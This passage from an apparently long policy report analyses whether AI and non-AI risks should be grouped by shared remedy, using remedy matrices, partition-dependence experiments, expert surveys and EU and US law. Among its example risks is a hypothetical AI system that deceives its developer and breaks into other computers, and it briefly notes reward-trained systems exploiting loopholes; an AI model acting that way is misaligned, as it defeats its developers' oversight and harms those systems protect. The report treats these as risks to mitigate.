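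Saeri and colleagues warn that how often documents mention a remedy doesn't necessarily reflect its importance. Only nine of the 831 remedies concern aligning models with human intentions, though this kind of training may do most to reduce C.

### What people did after real incidents

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, studied what people did after something had gone wrong, rather than advice like that in the 13 documents. They gathered 9,705 news articles from three AI incident databases and used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract every response that an article explicitly described. About 71% of the articles (6,893) mentioned at least one response.

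The same model then drafted categories from batches of these responses. The researchers compared the drafts by hand with Saeri and colleagues' taxonomy and added nine new subcategories to the original 23. Finally, the model labelled each article with up to five of the 32 subcategories. It assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 belonged to the new subcategories.

Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% expansion, relative to the 14,365 old labels. The new labels make up 40% of the total. The earlier taxonomy covered 98% of the recommended remedies but left out much of what people actually did.

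Four of the additions are whole categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and "avoidance and denial". An airline shutting down its chatbot after it misleads a customer is an example of the first, and a court fining a lawyer for citing invented cases is an example of the second. These responses mostly come after the harm and often from outside the company, which may be why documents written for developers cover them less.

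Some of the difference comes from where the category boundaries fall. The original taxonomy already listed emergency shutdowns under incident response and bans on high-stakes uses under access management, so restricting a system was not entirely new. News outlets are also more likely to cover a lawsuit than a company quietly repeating its safety tests. Because the unit of analysis is the article, an incident that many newspapers covered can count many times.

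"Avoidance and denial" covers companies that reject responsibility or refuse to change anything. It is not a remedy in the usual sense, since Popchanovska and colleagues say that such actions limit liability rather than directly reduce the harm. Similarly, the responses they extracted from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids include an apology as well as the removal of more than 50 channels. Anyone who uses the labels to build remedy profiles should first exclude the responses that protect only the company.

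The quality checks were modest. The researchers reviewed 300 labelled articles and adjusted their instructions until they agreed with the results. Changing the instructions moved each category's share by only 1% to 3%, which suggests the labels are stable but not that they are correct.

Despite its title, the study can't show what works, because it records responses but not their results. To find out whether withdrawing a feature prevents further harm, researchers would have to compare later harm from similar products whose makers did and didn't withdraw it. The main results also don't break responses down by type of risk, but researchers could do this fairly easily. One of the three databases also supplies incidents to an MIT project that classifies them by risk, so researchers could match the two sets of labels to see which responses people choose for which risks.

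### Datasets that link risks to remedies

Several documents already link measures to specific risks. The Unified Control Framework, one of the 13 documents that Saeri and colleagues used, links a control called "implement AI alignment validation system" to the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. The survey by Uuk and colleagues links 27 measures to four risks based on experts' opinions.

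*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the sources of risk in general-purpose AI and links them to measures for managing them. Saeri and colleagues consider it an especially promising model. Starting from the source suits developers, who can often act there. This approach is less complete for someone who wants to limit damage, because the best defence for a power grid may be unrelated to the source of the attack.

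*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes an interactive website where users can pick one of the 24 subdomains and see the risks, incidents and governance documents that belong to it. The site shows the datasets next to each other and leaves readers to work out the connections, which the paper calls "co-location rather than synthesis". Each incident has only one domain even if it involved several, which hides some of the overlap that matters for choosing remedies.

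When the site opened in April 2026, Michaels was still exploring a systematic link between risks and remedies. By August, the MIT AI Risk Initiative said the Navigator also connected remedies and expert assessments, but still described it as a prototype whose analyses may be preliminary. The Initiative also advises users to distinguish remedies from evidence that they work.

That advice matters when grouping risks with such a dataset, because a link shows only that a remedy is relevant. Replacing every figure above zero in the invented matrix with a 1 would lower the similarity of A and B from 0.74 to 0.58 and raise that of A and D from 0.45 to 0.67. A would then appear closer to the attack on infrastructure than to the other pathogen, because the table would no longer show that DNA screening does more against A than any other remedy. Rough scores would be enough to correct this. If the table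 gave 2 for reductions of 0.3 or more and 1 for smaller ones, A would again be closer to B (0.67) than to D (0.56).

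## Would grouping by remedy change research priorities?

A funder with a complete remedy matrix could decide what to pay for without grouping the risks. The funder would also need each risk's expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the expected harm is 30 for A (the pathogen made with AI help), 20 for B (the pathogen made without AI), 30 for C (the AI system that deceives its developer) and 20 for D (the AI-assisted attack on infrastructure). Screening DNA orders reduces A and B by 40% each, so it removes 0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 20 units. The table gives this total for each remedy, first with all four risks and then without B, which a funder who supports only work on AI risks would leave out.

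| Remedy | Harm removed, all risks | Harm removed, AI risks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model refusals and access limits | 15 | 15 |
| 2. Screening of DNA orders | 20 | 12 |
| 3. Monitoring of model behaviour and use | 19 | 19 |
| 4. Hardening of critical software | 14 | 14 |

Screening ranks last when only AI risks count and first when every risk counts, although it protects people equally well in both cases. When every risk counts, screening beats monitoring only if B's expected harm is above 17.5 units, but it is no longer last once that harm is above 5. A funder who is unsure about screening should therefore find out how dangerous B is, but someone who runs an AI programme has little reason to do so.

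### At the edge of a category

The funder with the complete matrix only adds up columns and gets the same answer however the risks are grouped. Grouping matters when a budget, a team or an estimate covers only one category.

Suppose an AI programme is responsible for A, C and D, and a biosecurity programme is responsible for B. The AI programme's staff calculate that screening removes 12 units, and the biosecurity staff calculate 8. If each programme pays only for remedies that remove at least 15 units, both reject screening, even though it removes 20 in total. They could share the cost, but only if someone noticed that both had rejected it. A single programme for {A, B}, the group that shares a remedy, would count all 20 units and pay for screening.

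Grouping by remedy may not always give the best result. Suppose two teams can each fund one remedy, and each picks the one that removes the most harm within its own group. Suppose also that the remedies act independently, so screening and monitoring together leave 0.6 × 0.8 of the harm from A.

| Who chooses | What they pay for | Total harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Teams by technology: {A, C, D} and {B} | Monitoring and screening | 36.6 |
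| Teams by intent: {A, B, D} and {C} | Screening and monitoring | 36.6 |
| Teams by remedy: {A, B} and {C, D} | Screening and hardening | 34.0 |
| One team for AI risks, which buys two remedies | Monitoring and refusals | 31.0 |

The teams grouped by remedy do slightly worse than the teams grouped by technology. For C and D, hardening removes 14 units and monitoring 13, so their team picks hardening. Monitoring would also have removed 6 units from A, but A belongs to the other team. The technology grouping does well only because B has its own team and budget, and that team buys screening, which also protects against A. The result is worst when nobody is responsible for B. In this example, giving every risk a budget matters more than putting each risk in the right group.

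Real risks and remedies can also lack a category. ALLFED says that emergency food fits poorly into funders' categories of AI, biology and climate. DNA screening would fit under biology in that scheme, even when the worry is an attacker with a chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, has three domains, which separate A, D and C. They leave out B because no company's model plays a part in it. These domains are a sensible way to assign tests of models, but a funder who copied them would also leave out B.

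### How categories change estimates

Categories can change the figures themselves as well as how people use them. Probability estimates and budgets tend to shift with how someone has divided the options, which psychologists call partition dependence.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) demonstrated the effect on probabilities in five studies. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call the equal share an "ignorance prior" because it is the estimate of someone who can't tell the categories apart.

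One of the studies, described in Fox, Bardolet and Lieb's *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (2005), tested members of the Decision Analysis Society, who research or practise methods for getting good probabilities from experts. The members estimated the probability that the society's size in five years would fall within each of five ranges. Half of them saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one above, while the others saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second, summed over the four ranges.

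In another study, business students estimated where two stock indices would stand at the end of the year. For the Jakarta index, which they knew almost nothing about, the median probability of a value of 4,000 or below was 25% when that range was one category out of four and 75% when it covered three out of four, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the categories would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ index, the medians were 25% and 50%.

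A simple formula makes the three results easier to compare:

estimate = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to the equal share, from 0 to 1. The decision analysts' equal shares were 20% and 80%, 60 points apart, and their estimates were 15 points apart, so *w* is 15/60, or 0.25. Their underlying belief would then be about 9%. The same calculation gives a *w* of 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for Jakarta. These figures are rough because they compare medians from different groups of people, and the analysts answered a different question from the students. But knowledge seems to weaken the effect without removing it, as Fox and Clemen also conclude. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, use a similar mixture to model surveys that experts complete online or in a workbook.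 They add a further bias, the pull of the answers an expert has just given.

Splitting a criterion can have the same effect as splitting an event. In a 1988 experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb review, business students weighted various features of a job. One group gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group was shown it as two features, the stability of the firm and the security of the particular post, and gave them 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 together. A funder who scores proposals on "harm to health" and on three kinds of economic harm may therefore give economic harm more weight than intended.

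The effect persists when money is at stake. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which people traded bets on events such as the temperature in Münster, Germany. A bet on 20 to 23.9 °C sold for an average of 0.354 and a bet on any higher temperature for 0.496, a total of 0.85. A single bet covering both ranges sold for only 0.707.

### How categories change budgets

Experiments on dividing money are closer to a funder's problem. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports six studies of how people distribute money and choices. In one, people divided a university's financial aid among students according to family income. Half saw five income categories up to $75,000 and one above, while the rest saw one category up to $75,000 and five above. The researchers told both groups that the categories were arbitrary and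 that they could give any category all of the money or none of it. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received 96% of the money in the first version and 48% in the second.

In both versions, the participants gave the most money to the poorest category rather than dividing it evenly. They had a clear and reasonable principle, but the categories still halved poorer families' share.

The same thing could happen to the four example risks. Suppose a funder has 12 units of money, divides it evenly between the groups, and then divides each group's money evenly among its risks.

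| Grouping | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By technology: {A, C, D} and {B} | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| By intent: {A, B, D} and {C} | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| By remedy: {A, B} and {C, D} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B gets half the money when risks are grouped by technology and a sixth when they are grouped by intent, though nobody has learned anything new about B. Grouping by remedy doesn't protect a budget from this partition dependence, because it gives an even result only when the two groups happen to be the same size. If someone split A into "virus made with AI help" and "bacterium made with AI help", each of the three pathogens would get 2 units, while C and D would keep 3 each.

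People usually go only partway towards an even split. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe an experiment where business students divided retirement savings among stocks, bonds and real estate. One fictional company sold two of the investments and another sold the third. The students first divided their money between the companies, then among each company's investments. An even split at each step would put 50% into an investment that was alone in its company and 25% into one that shared a company. The median share for real estate was 38% when it was alone, and 20% or 24% when it shared a company.

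A funder who behaved in this way might give equal weight to the even split and to expected harm. Based on expected harm alone, the funder would give B 2.4 of the 12 units. With equal weighting, B would get 4.2 units when risks are grouped by technology and 2.7 when they are grouped by remedy. This difference of 1.5 units is smaller than the one in the table but still more than a tenth of the budget.

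In the experiment most like a funder's situation, managers taking an executive business degree divided the capital of a company with three product divisions. The health-care division had one regional branch, and the other two had five between them. The managers had the same information about past results and prospects in every case. Health care got a median of 33% when they divided the capital among the three divisions, but 20% when they divided it among the six branches. An organisation that funds AI safety could expect a similar shift after moving a topic from a line within a programme to a programme of its own, even if its staff considered the change purely administrative.

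Some conditions reduce the effect. Fox, Ratner and Lieb found it weaker among people with more relevant experience and among people with strong preferences. Research cited by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb found that when a retirement plan offers a very large number of funds, savers concentrate their money in a few instead of spreading it over all of them. Someone with a list of 24 risks might do the same, which could leave some risks with nothing. One study of 165 large conglomerates found that they tended to invest too little in their strong divisions and too much in their weak ones. This tendency was weaker when managers owned more of the company, but grant-makers rarely own a stake in the results of their grants.

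### What replicated and what did not

Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, replicated the financial-aid result with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where students had been arguing about financial aid for years and might have had firm opinions. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received 94.7% of the money under one set of categories and 49.4% under the other, almost the same as in the original. The effect was still clear in a further experiment, where participants saw both sets of categories and picked one according to the last digit of their student number, which made it obvious that the categories were arbitrary. Warning a grants committee about partition dependence may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

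The replication record is more mixed for a study by Fox, Ratner and Lieb, which found that the way they divided sweets among bowls influenced which ones people took. Xing and colleagues report that three later attempts to reproduce this failed, though another team has since succeeded.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated with 603 Americans four studies from a 2003 paper by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. These studies changed the wording of a question but not the list of categories. For example, one version asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. The other asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven.

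The table gives each effect as the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the typical spread of the answers. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Question | Effect in the replication | Did it replicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 0.25 | Yes |
| A sports result, with seven possibilities | 0.15 | Yes, on one of two statistical tests |
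| Which of 30 companies' shares will do best? | 0.08 | No |
| A weather question where seven possibilities suggest a higher answer than two | 0.48 | Yes |
| Will a job candidate get an offer? | 0.40 | Yes |

Ding and Feldman also repeated a study in which people chose between two payments, one riskier than the other, instead of stating a probability. In the original, 23% took the riskier option when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% when it suggested many. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. This difference is in the opposite direction and could easily be due to chance. Unlike in the original, the participants were not playing for real rewards, which may have mattered.

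That failed replication is a reason for caution, because funders make choices as well as estimating probabilities. But it tested subtle wording, while a funder's programmes are an explicit list, like those that produced the large effect in the financial-aid studies. None of these experiments asked people to divide money among AI risks. The best guess is that programme categories would shift such a budget noticeably, and most for the risks the funder knows least about.

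### A ranking of 24 risks

The most ambitious attempt to rank AI risks is the three-round survey of 272 experts, known as a Delphi study, by Saeri and colleagues. The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, each expert scoring the severity only of risks in their own field. For each risk they spread their probability over five levels of harm in the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

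| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | With "pragmatic mitigations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 10% or less |

A funder shouldn't give much weight to the order of the risks, because the differences in severity are tiny and the uncertainty ranges for the chance of catastrophe overlap widely. The range is 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for power centralisation.

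The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues use "weapons and cyberattacks" for people deliberately using AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities" for abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so A and D could each count towards two of the top five places.

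A funder who gave each of the top five an equal share would then spend two-fifths of the money on two categories that partly describe the same events. The published averages are not enough to work out how a merged category would score. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 21.5% if both estimates describe exactly the same catastrophes, and 42.5% if they describe entirely different ones that could not happen together. Merging the two categories would also free a place in the top five for the sixth-ranked risk.

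"Competitive dynamics" is a cause of other risks on the list. So if a rushed developer released a model that helped a terrorist, an expert could reasonably count the same disaster under three of the five headings.

The survey also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality with 21.6% each. Disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of what is true are closely related. If the list had combined them, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts would have chosen the combined item, depending on how many chose both, and it could easily have come first. If the list had instead separated weapons from cyberattacks, either one alone might not have come first.

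Partition dependence could also affect the estimates themselves. An expert with no idea how harmful a risk would be might put 20% on each of the five levels, including "catastrophic". If experts gave this equal share a weight of 0.25, as the decision analysts seemed to, it would add 5 points to every estimate, and no risk could score below 5%. None of the 24 did, even with mitigations in place. This may be a coincidence, or experts may have good reasons to think that every one of these risks could turn into a catastrophe. To test for partition dependence, researchers could give some experts a scale with several levels above a million deaths and others a scale with several levels below it, then compare the total probability each group puts above a million. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

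The survey included the risk of harm to AI systems, in case they turn out to have interests that matter morally, but the scale's list of harms didn't cover it. Experts had trouble translating this risk into harm to people, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts.

To decide what to pay for, a funder needs to know how much each risk can be reduced as well as how the risks rank. The experts' estimates in the last column of the table show mitigations cutting the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, but the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. These estimates are for the whole package of mitigations, and the experts could imagine different measures because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short.

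### Ranking research areas

*Expert Survey* (2025) reports how 53 experts rated 105 areas of technical AI safety and security research, rather than the risks themselves. The experts scored each area for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress further work is likely to bring. The survey's measure of "promise" is the product of the two average scores, with a maximum of 25.

Research on forecasting what AI systems will be able to do ranked first. Six of the top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities. Each area's promise score is its importance score multiplied by its tractability score. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents scored 19.7 (4.67 × 4.22), and tests of hacking ability scored 19.1 (4.50 × 4.25).

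This is closer to grouping by remedy, because monitoring an agent can reveal both a deceptive system and a criminal's use of an obedient one. An area can score well even if nobody agrees on which risk it belongs to. But the choice of categories still affects the ranking. The list includes separate tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for hacking and for deception, so an expert who likes testing in general can raise the scores of several areas at once. Forecasting may be just as popular but take only one of the top ten places. A funder who supported the top ten equally would give 60% of the money to tests of dangerous capabilities, partly because the list divides that subject so finely.

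Each score also seems to rest on few ratings, nine for monitoring agents and four for testing hacking ability. If one of the four experts who rated hacking tests had scored their importance one point lower, the tests' promise score would have fallen from 19.1 to 18.1, more than the gap between the two areas. The survey is therefore a better guide to which areas belong near the top than to their order.

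A list of technical AI research also would not normally include DNA screening. The experts could rank the monitoring of agents above tests of hacking ability, but they could not tell a funder that screening by a laboratory supplier might do more about A than either. A survey that ranked remedies from AI safety, biosecurity and ordinary computer security on one scale would allow that comparison, though few experts know enough about all three fields.

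### A repair that serves every kind of attack

In computer security, AI and non-AI threats already compete for the same remedy, the repair of software flaws. In 2026 AI tools led to a surge in discovered flaws, and programmers have fixed only a small part of what the tools found. Finding flaws used to take scarce expertise. As it gets easier, the scarce resource becomes the time of software maintainers, who have to confirm each report, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else, and get users to install it.

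Repairing a flaw stops everyone who would exploit it, including the hacker in D, a criminal who has never used AI, and a deceptive AI system that tries to break into other computers. The remedy matrix has no row for that criminal. Suppose we add a row, E, for attacks on infrastructure without AI, with an expected harm of 20 units, and hardening removes 0.4 of that harm, as it does for D. Hardening then removes 22 units in total instead of 14, and moves from last place to first, ahead of screening. It ranked last only because the list of risks included pathogens made without AI but not hacking without AI.

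The label "AI" can also lead funders to put money into the wrong part of the work, because building a better tool for finding flaws counts as AI research and paying someone to maintain old but widely used software does not. Suppose AI tools report 1,000 real flaws a month and maintainers can repair 200, so the backlog grows by 800 a month. Doubling the number of reports would make it grow by 1,800 a month, while doubling the maintainers' capacity would slow its growth to 600. If attackers can use the same tools, the unrepaired flaws also become more dangerous.

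AI research could still be the better investment if it helped with the shortage of repairs. A tool that identifies the 200 flaws attackers are most likely to use would let the same number of repairs provide more protection, and a tool that writes reliable repairs would increase their number. A funder who groups by remedy would compare these tools with hiring more maintainers, because all three would increase the protection that repairs provide. In a programme defined by technology, the tools would compete for funding with research on deceptive AI systems, and the maintainers might not be eligible to apply.

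### Effect, cost and neglect

A remedy that helps against many risks can still be a poor use of money. A general measure, such as an awareness campaign, that reduced A, B, C and D by 3% each would remove 3 of the 100 units. A training method that reduced only C, but by 30%, would remove 9. A remedy's total depends on how much it reduces each risk as well as how many risks it reduces, and this applies to emergency food too.

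Cost can overturn the order again. Suppose that refusals and monitoring each cost $10 million, screening $20 million and hardening $40 million.

| Remedy | Harm removed, all risks | Cost | Harm removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and access limits | 15 | $10 million | 1.50 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 20 | $20 million | 1.00 |
| Monitoring | 19 | $10 million | 1.90 |
| Hardening | 14 | $40 million | 0.35 |

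Screening removes the most harm in total but ranks third in harm removed per dollar. A funder with $10 million would do best to choose monitoring, which is also what someone who counts only AI risks would choose. The two ways of counting can therefore lead to the same decision when the budget is small.

The funder should also ask what others will pay for anyway. If AI developers would build refusals and monitoring into their products without a grant, the funder's money adds little there, and screening is the best remaining option. Considering neglect also strengthens the case for remedies that belong to no single programme, because each programme's staff can assume someone else is handling them. The "promise" score in *Expert Survey* multiplies only importance and tractability, so it can't show whether an area already has enough money. Leading AI companies already test their models for several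 dangerous capabilities, so the next dollar may do more in an area with a lower score and fewer people working on it.

But developers may pay for less than the funder hopes. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the cost alone, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If they are right, safeguards on general-purpose models are underfunded as well as broad, and a funder who groups by remedy would still spend a good deal on AI systems themselves.

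## Would grouping by remedy change what the law covers?

A government can require the safeguards that developers would otherwise underfund. It first has to decide which systems, actors and acts the law applies to (its legal scope). Legislators do this by choosing a trigger, a condition that brings someone under the law.

A law can apply to people because they develop or use a certain technology, because they commit a harmful act, whatever tool they use, or because they control a point where a remedy would work. A law of the third kind can cover a company that makes DNA to order, even if the company has done nothing wrong and has no connection with AI.

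| Trigger | Example | Who has a duty | Example risks it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology | Developers of the largest AI models must look for dangerous capabilities | The developer | A, C and D |
| A harmful act | Nobody may make a biological weapon or break into a computer | Everybody | A, B and D |
| A point where a remedy works | DNA suppliers must screen orders | The supplier | A and B |

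The rows produce the same groups as sorting by technology, by intent and by a shared remedy. A ban on harmful acts misses C because courts can punish people and companies but not an AI system, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the developer was at fault. Such a ban also works mainly through fear of punishment, while screening works without it. Making a biological weapon has been a federal crime in the United States since 1990, so A and B are already illegal there, but an attacker who expects to die or to escape detection may not be deterred.

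### Why "AI" makes a poor legal definition

Jonas Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. He sets out six requirements for a legal definition. Some come from constitutional principles. For example, EU law may not go further than its aims require, and US courts can strike down a law so vague that people have to guess what it means. Others, such as flexibility, come from good legislative practice. The table shows how Schuett rates existing definitions of AI and three alternatives.

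| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out cases that need no regulation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Includes every case that needs it | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable without expert knowledge | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to apply with the information available | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
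| Flexible enough to survive technical change | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Many definitions describe AI as a system that achieves goals. Such definitions cover a program that plays board games, which needs no regulation. They could exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because the car doesn't achieve its goal. Other definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which is hard to define.

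One objection is that courts deal with vague terms all the time. Schuett replies that "AI" is unusually vague, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem.

Schuett would start from the risk that legislators want to reduce, then define its main causes, which may be technical approaches, applications or capabilities. A technical approach is how a system is made. Reinforcement learning, for instance, trains a system with rewards, and the system may find loopholes in them. An application is what people use a system for, such as facial recognition by the police. A capability is what a system can do, such as moving objects or making decisions without a person. For future systems that match people at most intellectual work, Schuett expects capabilities to be the most useful category. A law might cover systems that can repeatedly improve themselves, which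 would include some versions of C.

Schuett recommends combining the elements. His example is a law on police facial recognition systems that use supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled examples. The combination leaves out harmless systems, but it makes the law easier to escape. A police force could buy a system trained by another method and arrest the wrong person just as easily. None of the three elements covers every case that needs regulation, and a law that requires two of them at once will cover even fewer. Schuett also acknowledges that his verdicts are subjective.

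All of these elements describe the AI system, so a law built from them still could not cover B. Paul Waller, in *Defining artificial intelligence for regulation*, would instead regulate things people do that may harm others, whatever technology they use. In *AI or More?*, on Oxford Law Blogs, four lawyers propose applying the EU's risk-based rules to all digital technology. They were responding to a 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which they thought defined AI broadly enough to include calculators. Their proposal would end arguments over what counts as AI, but every software company would then have to work out whether its products were risky enough for the rules to impose duties.

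### How the EU's AI Act sets its scope

Under the final Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It may keep adapting after release but doesn't have to. The definition is still broad. The Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* notes that Google's autofill and the language model GPT-4 are both technically AI systems.

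Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself, because the duties depend on which of the Act's four tiers a system falls into. The Act bans a short list of practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some others, such as chatbots, must be identified as AI, and the rest face almost no requirements. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection.

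Schuett called the term "AI" in the 2021 draft an "empty shell" because lists of techniques and uses determined what the draft covered. The final Act has no list of techniques, so the definition of AI matters more, but the list of uses still determines who has many of the strictest duties.

General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has capabilities that could create "systemic" risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. This threshold is one-tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds only the EU threshold. Technical progress will make both thresholds less useful, but the European Commission can change the EU figure or add other indicators without a new law.

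The "Digital Omnibus", formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 and changed several of its dates.

| Rules | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, by listed use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
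| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Legislators delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but other parts of the Act went ahead. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August, along with duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a machine.

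The delay also reduces the Act's scope permanently for some products. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Two equally risky tools can therefore be subject to different requirements because one reached the market a month earlier. Tools meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

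Other amendments bring the Act closer to grouping by remedy. AI in machinery moves almost entirely from the Act to the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028. A manufacturer of factory robots will then find the rules on moving parts and on software in the same law. The amendments also narrow the meaning of "safety component" to exclude features that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone.

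### Is the Act based on risk?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that key provisions of the Act don't follow a genuine risk-based approach. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association with an interest in lighter rules, has promoted his study, but anyone can check the study's main points against the Act.

The Act sets its categories in advance rather than case by case. A program that finds duplicate records can fall into a high-risk category because of the sector that uses it, and its provider must then document why it is harmless. Systems built only for military use fall outside the Act, however dangerous they are. Providers of predictable, rule-based software can have many of the same duties as providers of a machine-learning system that nobody fully understands. The Act also has no general test for weighing benefits against risks, whereas EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer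 to show that a device's benefits outweigh its remaining risk.

These are good reasons to draw the categories more carefully, but they don't support a remedy trigger. The size of a risk helps determine how strict a rule should be, while a remedy trigger determines who has to follow it. Even if B were the largest of the four example risks, an AI developer could still do nothing about it.

Defenders of a technology trigger emphasise certainty. Deloitte's *Defining AI under the EU AI Act* argues that without a clear shared definition, EU countries could pass conflicting laws and divide the market. *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the term determines the duties of everyone who develops, distributes or uses such a system. A company can therefore find out what it has to do before anyone is hurt. A case-by-case assessment would be more accurate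 than fixed categories, but a small firm might have to pay for one just to learn whether the law applied.

The preamble to the Digital Omnibus adds another defence of a law on the technology. It lists dangers specific to AI systems, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, and describes the Act as a complement to existing product laws. If older laws miss those dangers, a law on AI fills a gap.

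A law that covers AI as a technology gives limited certainty about its scope, since the European Commission had to publish guidelines in February 2025 on what counts as an AI system. Such a law does identify who must comply, which is an advantage over laws against harmful acts, where nobody knows in advance who the offender will be. It has no such advantage over a law whose scope is set by remedy, because a DNA supplier is as easy to identify as an AI developer, and "a company that sells synthetic DNA" is easier to define than "AI".

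### Two laws on sexual images made without consent

The EU's new ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the law by putting a system on the market to make such images. It can also break the law with a system meant for something else, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second rule is based partly on remedy, because whether an image generator is legal can depend on its safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Safeguards must keep up with the state of the art, so a provider's duty grows as the available remedies improve.

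AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies how automated systems affect society, asked in April for a clear division of liability. It argued that developers who take proper precautions, including open-source developers, should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final text partly meets this request. When someone gets around the safeguards, the provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, given how the provider released it.

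Users have fewer duties, and the ban applies to them only if they intend to make such images. A copy of the amended Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) also shows an exemption for individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The students in Almendralejo would probably be exempt, although the company behind their app would not. National criminal law could still apply to the students.

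The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, subject to conditions such as harm or an intent to cause it. It covers real photographs and realistic fakes, whatever software made them. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act thus holds publishers liable for a harmful act, and it gives platforms a duty because they can apply a remedy.

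| | EU ban | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Realistic images, video or audio that AI made or made more explicit | Real or realistic fake images and video |
| Tools | AI systems only | Any, including a camera or ordinary editing software |
| Actors | Providers of AI systems, and users outside purely personal activity | People who publish or threaten to publish, and platforms that host users' content |
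| Earliest point at which it applies | When a provider puts the system on the market | When someone publishes an image or threatens to |
| Main gaps | Leaked photographs, fakes made without AI, and most private users | Images that nobody publishes or threatens to publish, and makers of the tools |

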